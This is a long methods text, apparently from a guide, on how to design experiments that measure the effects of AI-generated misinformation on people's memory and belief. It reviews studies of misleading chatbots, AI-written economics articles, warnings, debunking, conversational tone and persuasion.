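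Rating a claim before reading about it can also make people harder to mislead. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) asked some people to rate how interesting a set of headlines was and others to rate how truthful the headlines were. Everyone then rated the accuracy of these headlines and some new ones on a four-point scale. In the first experiment, people who had rated interest gave true headlines an average of 2.87 if they had seen them before and 2.65 if they had not. Those who had rated truthfulness gave averages of 2.81 and 2.76. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the pattern appeared again in a second experiment.

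*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* discusses one explanation, that people who judge a statement mentally tag it as true or false and can use the tag later. Someone who has tagged "The tram line made the roads safer" as doubtful may be more sceptical of an AI answer that implies it. Most people don't rate a claim before they ask a chatbot about it, so an experiment that begins with ratings could underestimate how much the answer misleads people in ordinary use.

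Researchers can check for this by randomly choosing half of each group to skip the first rating. The average credences after exposure might look like this, in an invented example:

| | Read the AI answer | Control arm | Effect of the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the claim beforehand | 46 | 38 | 8 points |
| Did not rate it beforehand | 58 | 40 | 18 points |

Here, asking for an early rating reduces the measured effect by more than half, although it barely changes the control arm's average. If the effects in the two rows were similar, the researchers could combine them and use the early ratings to measure each person's belief shift.

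### Separating the effect of time from the effect of testing

The simplest improvement to the robbery experiment would be to test some people only after a week. Suppose that a new control group, which had not taken the immediate test, gave false answers 18% of the time. The control group's rise from 10.8% to 20.4% could then be split into two parts:

Effect of time: 18.0 − 10.8 = 7.2 points

Effect of the first test: 20.4 − 18.0 = 2.4 points

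The chatbot groups would need the same addition. If people interviewed by the generative chatbot and tested only after a week gave false answers 33% of the time, the chatbot's lasting effect would be 33 − 18 = 15 percentage points, and no earlier test could have influenced that figure.

Keeping some of the probes for later is cheaper than adding these extra groups. Henderson and colleagues did this by using each repeated statement in only one of their four tests. In the robbery experiment, the interviews could include ten falsehoods instead of five, with five in the immediate test and five in the later one. Some falsehoods are easier to believe than others, so the researchers should randomly choose which five each person is tested on first. The first test could still affect the second, because answering any questions about the video may help people remember the rest of it.

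Researchers can also include new filler items in the later test. In *The AI Memory Gap*, participants worked on eight of ten problems and saw the other two only in the later memory test. Anyone who remembered working on those two was mistaken, so the rate of these errors gave a baseline for false recognition at the time of that test.

The wording of the questions should be balanced too, because answering yes counted as a false memory on all five critical items in the robbery experiment. Researchers could ask half the participants whether the robbers arrived by car and the other half whether they arrived on foot. If everyone had forgotten and 70% said yes to whichever question they were asked, 70% would answer the car question wrongly and 30% would answer the walking question wrongly. The average is 50%, as expected from people who don't know.

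Asking whether the robbers arrived on foot may remind people of the truth, so the safest place to balance the wording is the last test a person takes. The later effects of a true-or-false question can also depend on its right answer. *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* describes an earlier study in which these questions helped people learn the tested fact when the right answer was "true", and related facts when it was "false".

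### Delayed tests of corrections and AI conversations

A fact-checking experiment by Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), *Combatting rumors around the French election*, came close to separating the effect of time from the effect of testing. Americans read an article debunking a rumour, such as that Emmanuel Macron wore an earpiece during a debate. Everyone rated the rumour before and immediately after reading, and half then took a memory test about the article. A week later, everyone rated the rumour again and took the memory test.

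Average belief in the rumour fell from 4.41 to 1.78 on a scale from 0 to 10, then rose to 2.60 after a week, so about two thirds of the correction remained. People who had taken the early memory test were about 11 percentage points more accurate on details of the article a week later, but the test had almost no effect on belief in the rumour, which rose during the week by 0.81 points among people who had taken it and by 0.84 among those who had not.

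This suggests that a memory test is less likely to change people's beliefs than their memories, at least when the test is about a correction. But Fazio and colleagues asked everyone to rate the rumour immediately after reading, so their experiment can't show whether the rating itself affected beliefs a week later.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed people for a month to see whether talking with an AI system taught them to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four news headlines with pictures, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

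The conversations improved accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items people had discussed. But accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline was on fake items. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may gradually weaken people's ability to detect misinformation.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak because there was no control group that judged news items for a month without AI help. People may have put less effort into the last part of each session as the study went on. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better measure of lasting skill, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. This starting accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). People showed no sign of learning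 to spot fake news on their own, but the experiment doesn't establish that the AI system made them worse at it.

The difference between assisted and unassisted scores still matters for belief tests, because someone can learn from a chatbot that one picture is fake without getting any better at judging the next one. A delayed test can repeat the same claims to measure whether a belief lasts, or use new claims to measure whether people have learned a skill.

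### People who do not come back

Every delayed test loses some participants, which makes the results less precise and can bias them if different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose 40 of 100 chatbot users and 20 of 100 people in the control group hold a false belief, an effect of 20 points. If 20 of the misled chatbot users are annoyed by the experiment and don't return, 20 of the remaining 80 hold the belief, or 25%. If the control group loses 20 people at random, its rate stays at about 20%. The measured effect falls to about 5 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

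Dropout was not a serious problem in the robbery experiment, which lost 6 of 200 people, including one from the control group and one from the generative chatbot group. Even if one of these two had given five false answers and the other none, the generative chatbot group's rate of false answers after a week would have been 14 to 18 points higher than the control group's.

The other studies lost many more participants. Of the 477 people who began the fact-checking experiment, 341 returned a week later. Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, lost 28 to dropout, excluded 10 for failing attention checks, and analysed the remaining 67. Because they compared the same 67 people over time, dropout can't have caused the decline by changing who was in the sample. But people who complete three 40-minute sessions may not be typical, and the missing 36% might have had quite different results.

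Researchers can look for bias from dropout by comparing the early answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. They can't do this for people tested only after a delay, because those who drop out never report what they believed. Asking a few unrelated questions at the start, about age, education and use of AI, makes some comparison possible.

It is better to keep people from dropping out. Henderson and colleagues recruited people with a good record of completing online studies, paid them for the first two sessions only after the second, and added a bonus for finishing. Of the 631 people who started, 526 attempted the last test a month later. The analysis included the earlier answers of people who left partway through. Strict recruitment may select unusually conscientious people. Henderson and colleagues sent the debriefing to everyone who dropped out, which is especially important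 when an experiment has given people false beliefs.

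## Remembering what the AI said and believing it: a misleading article on economics

People in the robbery experiment had watched the event themselves, so remembering a tattoo was much the same as believing that a robber had one. When people only read about something, they can remember exactly what an AI-written article claimed and reject it, or forget the article and still believe its claim. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether warnings and corrections stop a misleading article from affecting how people reason. Warning people about AI made them trust it less, but did not reliably stop the article from affecting their reasoning.

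### Two articles in favour of trickle-down economics

Both experiments were about trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and rich people eventually benefit everyone. Pilot tests suggested that people tend to have heard of the idea without knowing much about it or holding a firm view. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each experiment to six groups of about 100, and the final samples were 603 and 620 Americans.

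For the first experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case in favour and edited two of its responses into a 529-word article. Some participants read that ChatGPT had written it, and others that a human called Alex Kennedy had. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold. The control group read an article about the retirement of a fictional radio host, which included a few remarks about the economy so that the later questions would not seem odd.

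Three more groups read the ChatGPT version with added text. One group first read a passage praising AI systems. Another first read a warning that AI systems can repeat human biases and state falsehoods. The last group read the article and then saw ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make mistakes.

Everyone then spent one minute on a word puzzle as a distraction, so the results describe only the first few minutes after reading. Participants next rated seven statements, such as "Reducing taxes for corporations and higher-income earners would ultimately benefit all of society", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Spearing and colleagues call the average rating "misinformation reliance". A separate set of eight statements, such as "I trust AI-generated content", measured trust in AI. Each set included two statements worded in the opposite direction, which partly guards against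 the tendency to agree with any statement.

The second experiment used a new article with seven misleading arguments, which 59 people in a pilot test had rated the most persuasive of 20. One argument cited a professor whose conference talk reported a 30% rise in innovation and patent filings after tax incentives for technology startups. The professor, the conference and the finding were made up. The warning was longer this time and described how AI systems invent experts, statistics and studies.

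The researchers also added a debunking, a 77-word correction that followed the article. It said that some of the arguments were misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and it summarised criticisms of trickle-down economics. One group got only the warning, one got only the debunking, and one got both.

### What the warning and the debunking changed

Both articles made people agree more with the seven statements, whichever author the articles named. The table shows approximately how many standard deviations each group scored above the control group, estimated from the paper's test statistics on the assumption that the groups were of equal size.

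| What the group read | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Article by "Alex Kennedy" | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article by ChatGPT | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT article with disclaimer | 0.58 | – |
| ChatGPT article with warning | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT article with debunking | – | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT article with warning and debunking | – | 0.20 |

The named author made no significant difference in either experiment. In both, however, the article had a slightly larger effect under ChatGPT's name, by nearly the same amount, and the difference falls just short of significance when the two experiments are combined. People were clearly not more sceptical of the AI version, and may have been slightly less sceptical of it.

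In the second experiment, the warning removed about 30% of the article's effect, the debunking about 43%, and the two together about 76%. The warning and debunking groups did not differ significantly from each other, as Spearing and colleagues acknowledge, so the data don't support the conclusion that debunking works and warnings don't, even though the reduction was significant for the debunking alone and not for the warning alone.

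They also suggest that the warning helped when a debunking followed it, but it lowered scores by almost as much on its own (about 0.25 standard deviations) as when added to the debunking (about 0.28). Only the second reduction was significant, though both were close to the threshold. The warning in the first experiment lowered scores by only 0.07. The longer version may have worked better because it described the kinds of invented evidence that the second article contained.

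The warning and debunking together appear to have removed most of the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues conclude that they eliminated it, but that is less certain. People who got both still scored 0.20 standard deviations above the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.48. Their Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no remaining effect over some remaining effect by only about two to one.

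The control group also makes the debunking hard to judge. The debunking included arguments against trickle-down economics, which could lower agreement even among people who had never seen the misleading article. Suppose that the average ratings were as follows:

| | No debunking | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral article | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Misleading article | 5.5 | 4.3 |

People who read the misleading article and the debunking score only 0.3 points higher than the usual control group (4.3 − 4.0), so the correction seems to have removed most of the article's 1.5-point effect. But they score 0.9 points higher than people who read only the debunking (4.3 − 3.4), so the article still has more than half of its original effect. The first comparison understates the remaining effect because the debunking's new arguments against the theory also lower scores. The experiment had no group that read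 only the debunking, so this could have happened there too.

### Distrusting the source and using the claim

The first experiment shows that people's trust in AI can fall much more than their belief in what it says. The warning lowered trust in AI by about 0.43 standard deviations but lowered reliance on the article by only 0.07. The passage praising AI did not significantly change either.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the article may not have known enough about economics to find its flaws. Readers given a general warning learn that something may be wrong but not what, so they have nothing to replace the false claim with. People may also assume they would notice any falsehood and decide the warning is meant for others. The researchers expect warnings about a source to work best on people with moderate knowledge of the topic, who can think of counterarguments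 but may not bother unless something makes them suspicious.

Warnings do seem to help in some settings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a warning made people rate false AI-generated content as less truthful without significantly changing their ratings of genuine content. Those participants were judging whether the content was true rather than using it to think about something else. Spearing and colleagues did not test an accurate article, so they could not measure whether their warning also made people ignore good information.

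Unlike a warning, a fluent style can make people trust an AI more. In research by communication scientists at Radboud University, described in the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar result from Penn State, where people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

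When an eloquent, wrong system and a curt, correct one get equal ratings, users may have missed the errors, or some may have noticed them and still preferred the pleasanter system. To find out, researchers could vary style and accuracy separately, so that people use an eloquent or a curt system that is either right or wrong, and then ask about the specific points the wrong systems got wrong. If users of the eloquent, wrong system believe more of the errors than users of the curt, wrong one, its style has misled them. If they only rate it higher, they may just have enjoyed using it.

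### Why corrected claims keep their influence

People often keep using a claim in their reasoning even after a clear and credible correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the warehouse fire study by Connor Desai and Reimers, for example, someone might know that the closet was empty and still blame gas cylinders when asked why the fire spread so quickly.

The continued influence effect is closely related to belief perseverance, but researchers usually detect it from the inferences people make rather than just by asking whether the claim is true. Spearing and colleagues use the term both for people who read the debunking and for people who read only the warning. The term fits the debunking better, because the warning came before the article and corrected nothing in it.

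One explanation is that a correction adds a second memory, "that was false", without erasing the memory of the claim. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025), people can reject the claim if they recall the correction along with it, but if they recall only the claim, they may take its familiarity as a sign that it is true.

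Wahlheim and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this account. People rated statements, read corrections, and rated the statements again immediately and a month later. Among people who did not remember the corrections, belief in the false statements moved back towards its original level. It did not rise above that level, so repeating the falsehoods to correct them had not left people believing them more than before. The study compared different people, though, and those who found a correction convincing may have remembered it better.

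Another explanation is that people need to see the true version alongside a reminder of the false one, so that they can store both as one memory that includes which is which. In the studies that Wahlheim and colleagues review, corrections that showed both versions, labelled as correct and incorrect, improved memory and belief more than the true version alone.

The debunking in the economics experiment did neither of these things very well. It did not go through the seven arguments, and a reader who remembered the 30% rise in innovation and patent filings had no way to tell whether that was one of the misleading ones. This may partly explain its modest effect of 0.36 standard deviations, compared with the average of 0.82 that Spearing and colleagues cite for corrections in earlier research.

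### Four patterns of memory and belief

When researchers ask readers to recall an article's claims, a correct answer shows that they read and remembered the article, but not that they believed it. A historian, for example, can describe a conspiracy theory accurately without believing it.

Readers can also remember a claim after forgetting its source. Memory of where information came from, which psychologists call source memory, often doesn't last as long as memory of the information itself. Someone who would distrust an AI-written article may later think, "I read somewhere that tax cuts raise wages", and not distrust the claim because they have forgotten that it came from an AI.

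Suppose a city installs new street lamps and an AI-written article says that burglaries then rose by 15%, when they actually stayed the same. A hundred people read the article, and a week later researchers ask them what happened to burglaries and what the article said had happened.

| | Believes that burglaries rose | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers the article's claim | 30 | 28 |
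| Does not remember it | 17 | 25 |

With a memory test alone, the researchers would learn only that 58 of the 100 readers remember the claim. If they treated those 58 as misled, they would wrongly include the 28 who remember the claim but reject it, and miss the 17 who have forgotten the article but believe that burglaries rose. In total, they would misclassify 45 readers.

On the belief question, 47 people say they believe the falsehood. If 12 out of 100 people in a control group also believe it, the article increased belief by 35 percentage points.

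Some of the 17 people who believe the claim without remembering the article would have believed it anyway. At the control arm's rate of 12%, about 5 of the 42 readers who don't remember the claim would think that burglaries rose (0.12 × 42). The other 12 of the 17 probably got the idea from the article and forgot where it came from. This estimate is rough because people who forget an article may have read it less carefully and may differ from the control arm in other ways.

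The article has not misled the 28 people who remember the claim and reject it so far, but some of them may reject it only because they remember that an AI system wrote the article. A later test might find that a few have forgotten who wrote it and now believe the claim. The researchers would miss this change if they asked only once.

### Questions that tell memory from belief

The most direct method is to ask two versions of the same question. "According to the article, did burglaries rise, fall or stay the same?" tests memory, and "In fact, did burglaries rise, fall or stay the same?" tests belief. It is better to ask the belief question first, without mentioning the article, because people who have just reported the article's claim may repeat it to be consistent, or may realise that the researchers doubt the article and change their answer.

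Spearing and colleagues asked participants only to rate their agreement with the statements, after telling them that the study was about how people process information on economic affairs. Some participants may have treated the statements as a comprehension test and answered based on what the article said. Following the ratings with a few questions about the article's content would have helped show how much of the effect was belief.

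Source questions ask where someone learned a claim. Participants could choose between an article by an AI system, an article by a person, something they knew before the study, and "don't know". Some claims should be fillers that appeared in none of the articles, to measure how often people guess. Wahlheim and colleagues measure both belief and memory by having people rate how true a headline is and then report whether they remember a correction of it, immediately and after a week or a month.

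Inference questions test whether people believe a claim without mentioning it. Researchers could ask, "What would you expect to happen to crime in another city that installs the same lamps?" Someone who believes that the lamps led to more burglaries will probably expect more crime. Leaving out the claim makes the question less likely to give people the false belief or reveal the study's purpose. The question can also detect an influence that people would deny if asked directly.

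Inference questions have a disadvantage, because the answers also depend on a person's other beliefs. One reader may accept the 15% rise but think it was a coincidence, and another may reject it but expect more crime because bright lamps help burglars see. Inference questions therefore need a control arm and usually more participants. The seven statements in the economics experiment were only partly inference questions. They did not repeat the article's invented studies, but the one about tax cuts benefiting all of society is close to the article's main conclusion.

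Researchers can also attach consequences to people's answers, such as a small payment for each correct answer about the burglaries. Anyone who repeats a claim they don't believe then risks losing money. Researchers should announce the payment only after people have read the article, since it can change how they treat the AI system as well as how honestly they answer. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people sought and followed wrong AI advice less when they earned money for accuracy and lost money for errors.

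Some choices are poor measures of belief. In the study by Costello and colleagues, people believed a conspiracy theory more after a model argued for it, but the mock social media posts they wrote hardly changed. Paying people for correct answers also requires answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong, which is a serious difficulty in economics.

### Opinions about taxes and false beliefs about evidence

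Agreeing that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society is not the same kind of mistake as remembering that a robber had a tattoo when the video shows no tattoo. The statement about taxes is partly a prediction about a policy whose date and size are unspecified, and partly a judgement about what counts as a benefit, so two people could agree on every economic fact and still rate it differently.

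The score in the economics experiment is therefore closer to a measure of attitude than of false belief. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. The article persuaded people, but the ratings don't measure how many of them ended up believing something false.

The second article contained falsehoods that would have made better critical items, such as its invented study. An item about that study would need to name the invented professor and conference. Without those names, a statement such as "A study presented at an economics conference found that tax incentives for startups raised patent filings by 30%" could be true, because a real study might have found something similar. The researchers would still have to ask about belief separately from memory, because people may recognise the professor's name without believing that the study exists.

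A false belief about evidence can also support a conclusion that happens to be true. Tax incentives for startups may well increase innovation, although the professor who supposedly proved it does not exist. Researchers should ask about the evidence and the conclusion separately:

| Probe | What agreement means |
|---|---|
| "Professor Michael Roberts has published evidence that tax incentives raise innovation." | A false belief about evidence |
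| "Most studies find that tax cuts for high earners raise the wages of low-paid workers." | True or false, depending on a review of the research |
| "Tax cuts for high earners benefit all of society." | Partly a factual belief and partly an opinion |

The probe about most studies is probably the most useful for a contested subject, because people can get the answer wrong and researchers don't have to settle the political argument to score it. They would have to decide in advance which studies count, and drop the probe if experts disagree about what the research shows. Researchers can be certain that the belief about the invented professor is false, but people may forget the name within days and keep the opinion the article gave them for much longer.

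## Reading a summary or talking to a chatbot

Everyone who read the same version of the economics article saw the same words, but people who talk with a chatbot get different answers depending on what they ask, and they can argue or change the subject. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested whether false details create more false memories in a conversation than in a written summary. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, but a chatbot differs from a summary in several ways besides letting people reply, and any of them could explain the result.

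### One article, five follow-ups

The 180 participants each read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short filler task, the researchers randomly assigned 36 people to each of five groups. The control group got nothing more. Two groups read a GPT-4o summary of the article, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got a version that mixed false details with the facts.

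Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten were about its key points and five about the planted falsehoods. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and also rated their confidence.

In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a news report on the study, Hedrih (2026) writes that people who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group and remembered the fewest true points. They were also the least confident in their memories, perhaps because some of them noticed that the chatbot and the article didn't match. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post about the experiment, puts their false memories at 2.92 times the control group's. The ratio alone doesn't show how much harm was done, since it could mean a rise from 5% to about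 15% or from 20% to about 58%.

The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both can be right, because an experiment with groups of 36 could easily have missed a real effect. It had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The average misinformation effect in 50 years of research is only slightly larger than two thirds of a standard deviation.

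The direct comparison between the two misleading versions is more useful here. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers carried out the work, describes false recollection as significantly higher with the chatbot than with misleading text. But discussing an article might confuse people about what was in it even when the chatbot is honest. The honest groups make it possible to subtract this effect, as in these invented rates of false answers:

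| | Honest | Misleading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Chatbot | 15% | 34% | 19 points |

The misleading chatbot's rate is 14 points higher than the misleading summary's, but the honest chatbot's rate is also 4 points higher than the honest summary's. The falsehoods raise the rate by 19 points in the conversation and 9 points in the summary, a difference of 10 points.

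The questions were also about the article's content, so they tested memory rather than belief. Someone who believed a falsehood but remembered that it came from the chatbot would answer "no", and the test would record no harm.

### Nine minutes of conversation and 200 words of text

A much larger study found that conversation also changes political attitudes more than reading does. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to persuade tens of thousands of UK adults on political issues. Most talked with a model, but some read a 200-word message that a model had written. The preprint reports that talking with GPT-4o moved attitudes 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading its message did, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52% more.

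These figures also imply how much the messages did on their own:

GPT-4o: 2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 points

GPT-4.5: 3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9 points

The short messages therefore had roughly 70% of the effect of the conversations. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one minute, so the messages were probably more persuasive per minute.

The conversations may have persuaded people more because they contained more information. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different instructions to the models, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, a GPT-4o conversation would need about ten more claims than the message for information to explain the whole gap (2.94 ÷ 0.30 = 9.8). The average conversation across all the models contained only 5.6 claims, so information probably explains only part of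 the gap. This estimate is rough because the rate may not hold between formats.

The study measured attitudes toward policies, not factual beliefs, so it can't show that conversations create more false beliefs than text does. An AI fact-checker judged about 19% of the models' claims to be inaccurate, but people can accept a false statistic without changing their opinion, or change their opinion because of a true one.

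In one part of the study, the researchers told a version of the Llama model to use made-up information. The share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model did not become significantly more persuasive. People may have left those conversations with more false beliefs, which an attitude scale would not detect.

### A friendly tone without a conversation

A chatbot's tone could also explain some of its advantage over a summary. *Chat but Verify*, the Liao and Sundar study behind the Penn State finding mentioned earlier, tested tone with almost no interaction. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each sent it one sample question and got an answer containing false information, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against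 cancer.

Liao and Sundar explain the greater trust in conversational answers by saying that the style makes people less likely to think of the system as a machine that can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

Because each person sent only one message, this was closer to reading a fixed text than to having a conversation. A written summary could use the same friendly style. An experiment that compares a dry summary with a friendly chatbot might find a difference because of the style, even if being able to reply has no effect.

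Liao and Sundar measured trust and credibility, not belief. The claim about ginger is so far-fetched that its average rating could rise from "not at all credible" to "not very credible" without anybody believing it.

### Why conversations are harder to test

In a conversation, which falsehood a person hears can depend on what they say. In an example from the blog post about *Slip Through the Chat*, a participant mentions regulation, and the chatbot responds by bringing up rumours that government security grants for small shops are a pretext for surveillance. It then asks for the participant's view on security and privacy. Someone who talked only about the cost of stolen goods might have heard these rumours later, in different words, or not at all.

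People can also end the conversation before the falsehood comes up. In the persuasion study, they had up to ten turns but could leave after two and still get their fixed fee. The model may also fail to present the falsehood. GPT-4o, for example, failed to argue for a conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. A chatbot may also state a falsehood in its second message and withdraw it in the fourth, when the person asks for a source. Researchers should decide before collecting data whether a withdrawn falsehood counts as exposure.

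These differences don't make a good natural experiment for testing whether people who hear a falsehood more often come to believe it more, because people steer conversations according to what they already think. A sceptic who keeps challenging a claim may make the chatbot repeat it five times, while someone who accepts it straight away hears it once. People who heard the claim more often would then believe it less, even if each repetition made it slightly more convincing.

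Conversations take longer than reading, so more people may quit. In the persuasion study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rates differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

### The effect per person assigned and per person exposed

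Suppose researchers instruct a chatbot to say, falsely, that a town's tap water failed a test for lead. They assign 100 people to this chatbot and 100 to a control arm with an honest one. The false claim comes up in 70 of the misleading conversations and in none of the honest ones. Afterwards, 41 people in the misleading arm and 20 in the control arm believe it, a difference of 21.

Effect per person assigned: 21 ÷ 100 = 21 percentage points

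Effect per person exposed: 21 ÷ 70 = 30 percentage points

The first figure requires only random assignment. The second also requires that the misleading chatbot did not change belief in the claim among the 30 people who never encountered it. This assumption could be wrong, because the chatbot might have told some of them that the town had neglected its pipes, and they might have inferred the claim from that. If 6 of the 21 extra believers came from this group, the effect on people who encountered the claim would be only 15 ÷ 70, or about 21 points.

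Comparing the 70 people who met the claim with the 30 who didn't would give the wrong answer. Suppose that the claim came up mostly when people asked about lead, and that these people were already worried about it:

| | People who ask about lead | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading chatbot | 38 of 70 believe the claim (54%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Control arm | 17 of 70 (24%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

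The effect on people who ask about lead is 54 − 24 = 30 points. The shortcut gives 54 − 10 = 44 points because it includes 14 points that were there before anyone talked to the chatbot. Researchers often can't fill in the bottom row, because they don't know who in the control arm would have met the claim. Dividing 21 by 70 gives the same answer without that information.

The division doesn't make the result more certain. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 33 points for the effect per person assigned, and from about 12 to 48 points for the effect per person exposed.

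Whether a chatbot looks worse than a summary can also depend on which figure is used. If a summary with the same claim raises belief by 25 points, and every reader notices the claim, the summary is more harmful per person assigned (25 points compared with 21), but the chatbot is more harmful per person exposed (30 compared with 25). The comparison per person assigned is the one to use for measuring how much damage a system does to its users, and the comparison per person exposed is the one to use for studying whether conversation makes a falsehood more convincing.

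Neither figure applies directly to the public. People in experiments are paid to talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether people would keep up long political conversations with an AI system without pay. If only 10% of a chatbot's ordinary users saw the claim about lead, and it affected them as much as it did the participants, belief among all users would rise by 3 points.

The same reasoning applies to tools for checking answers. Liao and Sundar randomly gave people one of four versions of the health assistant: one with no verification tool, one with a small warning icon, one with a button they had to click before going on, and one with a button they could ignore. According to McVerry, nearly half of people verified the information when they had the option, and trust fell only among those who clicked.

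People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so comparing them with people who ignore the button would exaggerate its benefit. The compulsory button gives better evidence because researchers can compare everyone who had it with everyone who had no tool. They can also estimate the effect of clicking the optional button. If that button lowered the group's average credibility rating by 0.3 points and half the group clicked, then clicking lowered the ratings of those who clicked by an average of 0.6 points. This again assumes that the button doesn't affect people who ignore it, but seeing it might reassure them that the answer is reliable.

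### Making conversations comparable

Scripting some of the turns is a partial solution. The chatbot could talk freely but always state the false claim in its third message, in the same words, so that nearly everyone who stays that long reads the claim at the same point. The scripted interviewer in the robbery experiment kept to fixed questions throughout. But a scripted line may have nothing to do with what the person has just typed, which makes the chatbot seem odd and perhaps less believable. Letting the model write its own lead-in to the fixed sentence would help.

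Researchers can also give one person's transcript to another person to read. The reader sees the same words, the same repetitions and the same tone as the person who had the conversation, but takes no part in it. Suppose that a scripted line brings up the claim about lead in every conversation, and that the results are as follows:

| Group | Believe the claim |
|---|---|
| Honest conversation | 20% |
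| Short misleading summary | 32% |
| Another person's misleading conversation, as a transcript | 42% |
| Own misleading conversation | 50% |

The result for the conversation is 18 points higher than for the summary. Only 8 of those points come from taking part, which is the difference between the conversation (50) and the transcript (42). The other 10 are the difference between the transcript and the summary, and could come from the transcript's length, its tone or how often it repeats the claim. Repetition is a serious possibility, because Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions increased false memories, and other work in which confirming a witness's mistakes also increased them.

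Taking part in a conversation still differs from reading a transcript in several ways. A reader may skim a stranger's conversation, and may not have asked the same questions. To keep attention similar, researchers could show the transcript one message at a time and have readers type what they would say at each turn. Both groups would then write about the same amount, but only people in live conversations would get replies to what they wrote.

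A third method is to let the conversations run freely and code the transcripts afterwards. Coders record whether the chatbot stated the claim, how often, and whether it retracted it. As with free answers, they should work blind, in this case without knowing what each participant ended up believing. Software can do much of this work. In the persuasion study, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and on a sample of messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. People should still check a sample for implied claims.

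Coding errors change the estimated effect per person exposed. If the coders find the claim about lead in only 60 of the 70 conversations that contain it, the estimate rises from 30 to 35 points (21 ÷ 0.60). The estimated effect per person assigned stays at 21 points because it doesn't depend on the coding.

What a researcher can conclude about interaction depends on what the misleading conversation is compared with:

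| Comparison group | What differs from the misleading conversation |
|---|---|
| Honest conversation | The falsehoods, and where they lead the conversation |
| Short misleading summary | Length, repetition, tone, attention and interaction |
| Misleading text with the same length, tone and repetition | Attention and interaction |
| Another person's transcript | Attention, personal relevance and interaction |
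| Another person's transcript, with readers typing their own replies | Personal relevance, and whether the chatbot responds to what they type |

If researchers can add only one group besides the misleading and honest conversations, transcript readers are probably the best choice. The transcripts already exist, so researchers don't have to write texts that match each conversation in length and tone. This group also shows how much the same words harm people who never talked to the chatbot.

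## Measuring how sure readers are: wrong AI answers to quiz questions

Two people can give the same false answer even though one is certain of it and the other is guessing. Quizzes are a good way to study this difference because each answer is right or wrong and researchers can also ask people how sure they are. In the quiz experiments below, wrong AI advice made people much less accurate, and in one of them it also made people far more confident. But people still had the advice at hand when they answered, so the results show how much they relied on it rather than what they would have believed the next day.

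### Wrong answers about films

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong. Stronger models were often right on all but the hardest question, so the experiments measure how people respond to wrong answers but not how often people receive them.

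Some participants had no AI advice. Others could ask for it on each question or, in Study 4, saw it automatically. Everyone typed their own answer and could say "I don't know". The basic pay was £0.30. In Studies 2 to 4, a random half of the participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". The table shows the results for the other half, whose answers did not affect their pay.

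| Study | AI advice | Correct | Don't know | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
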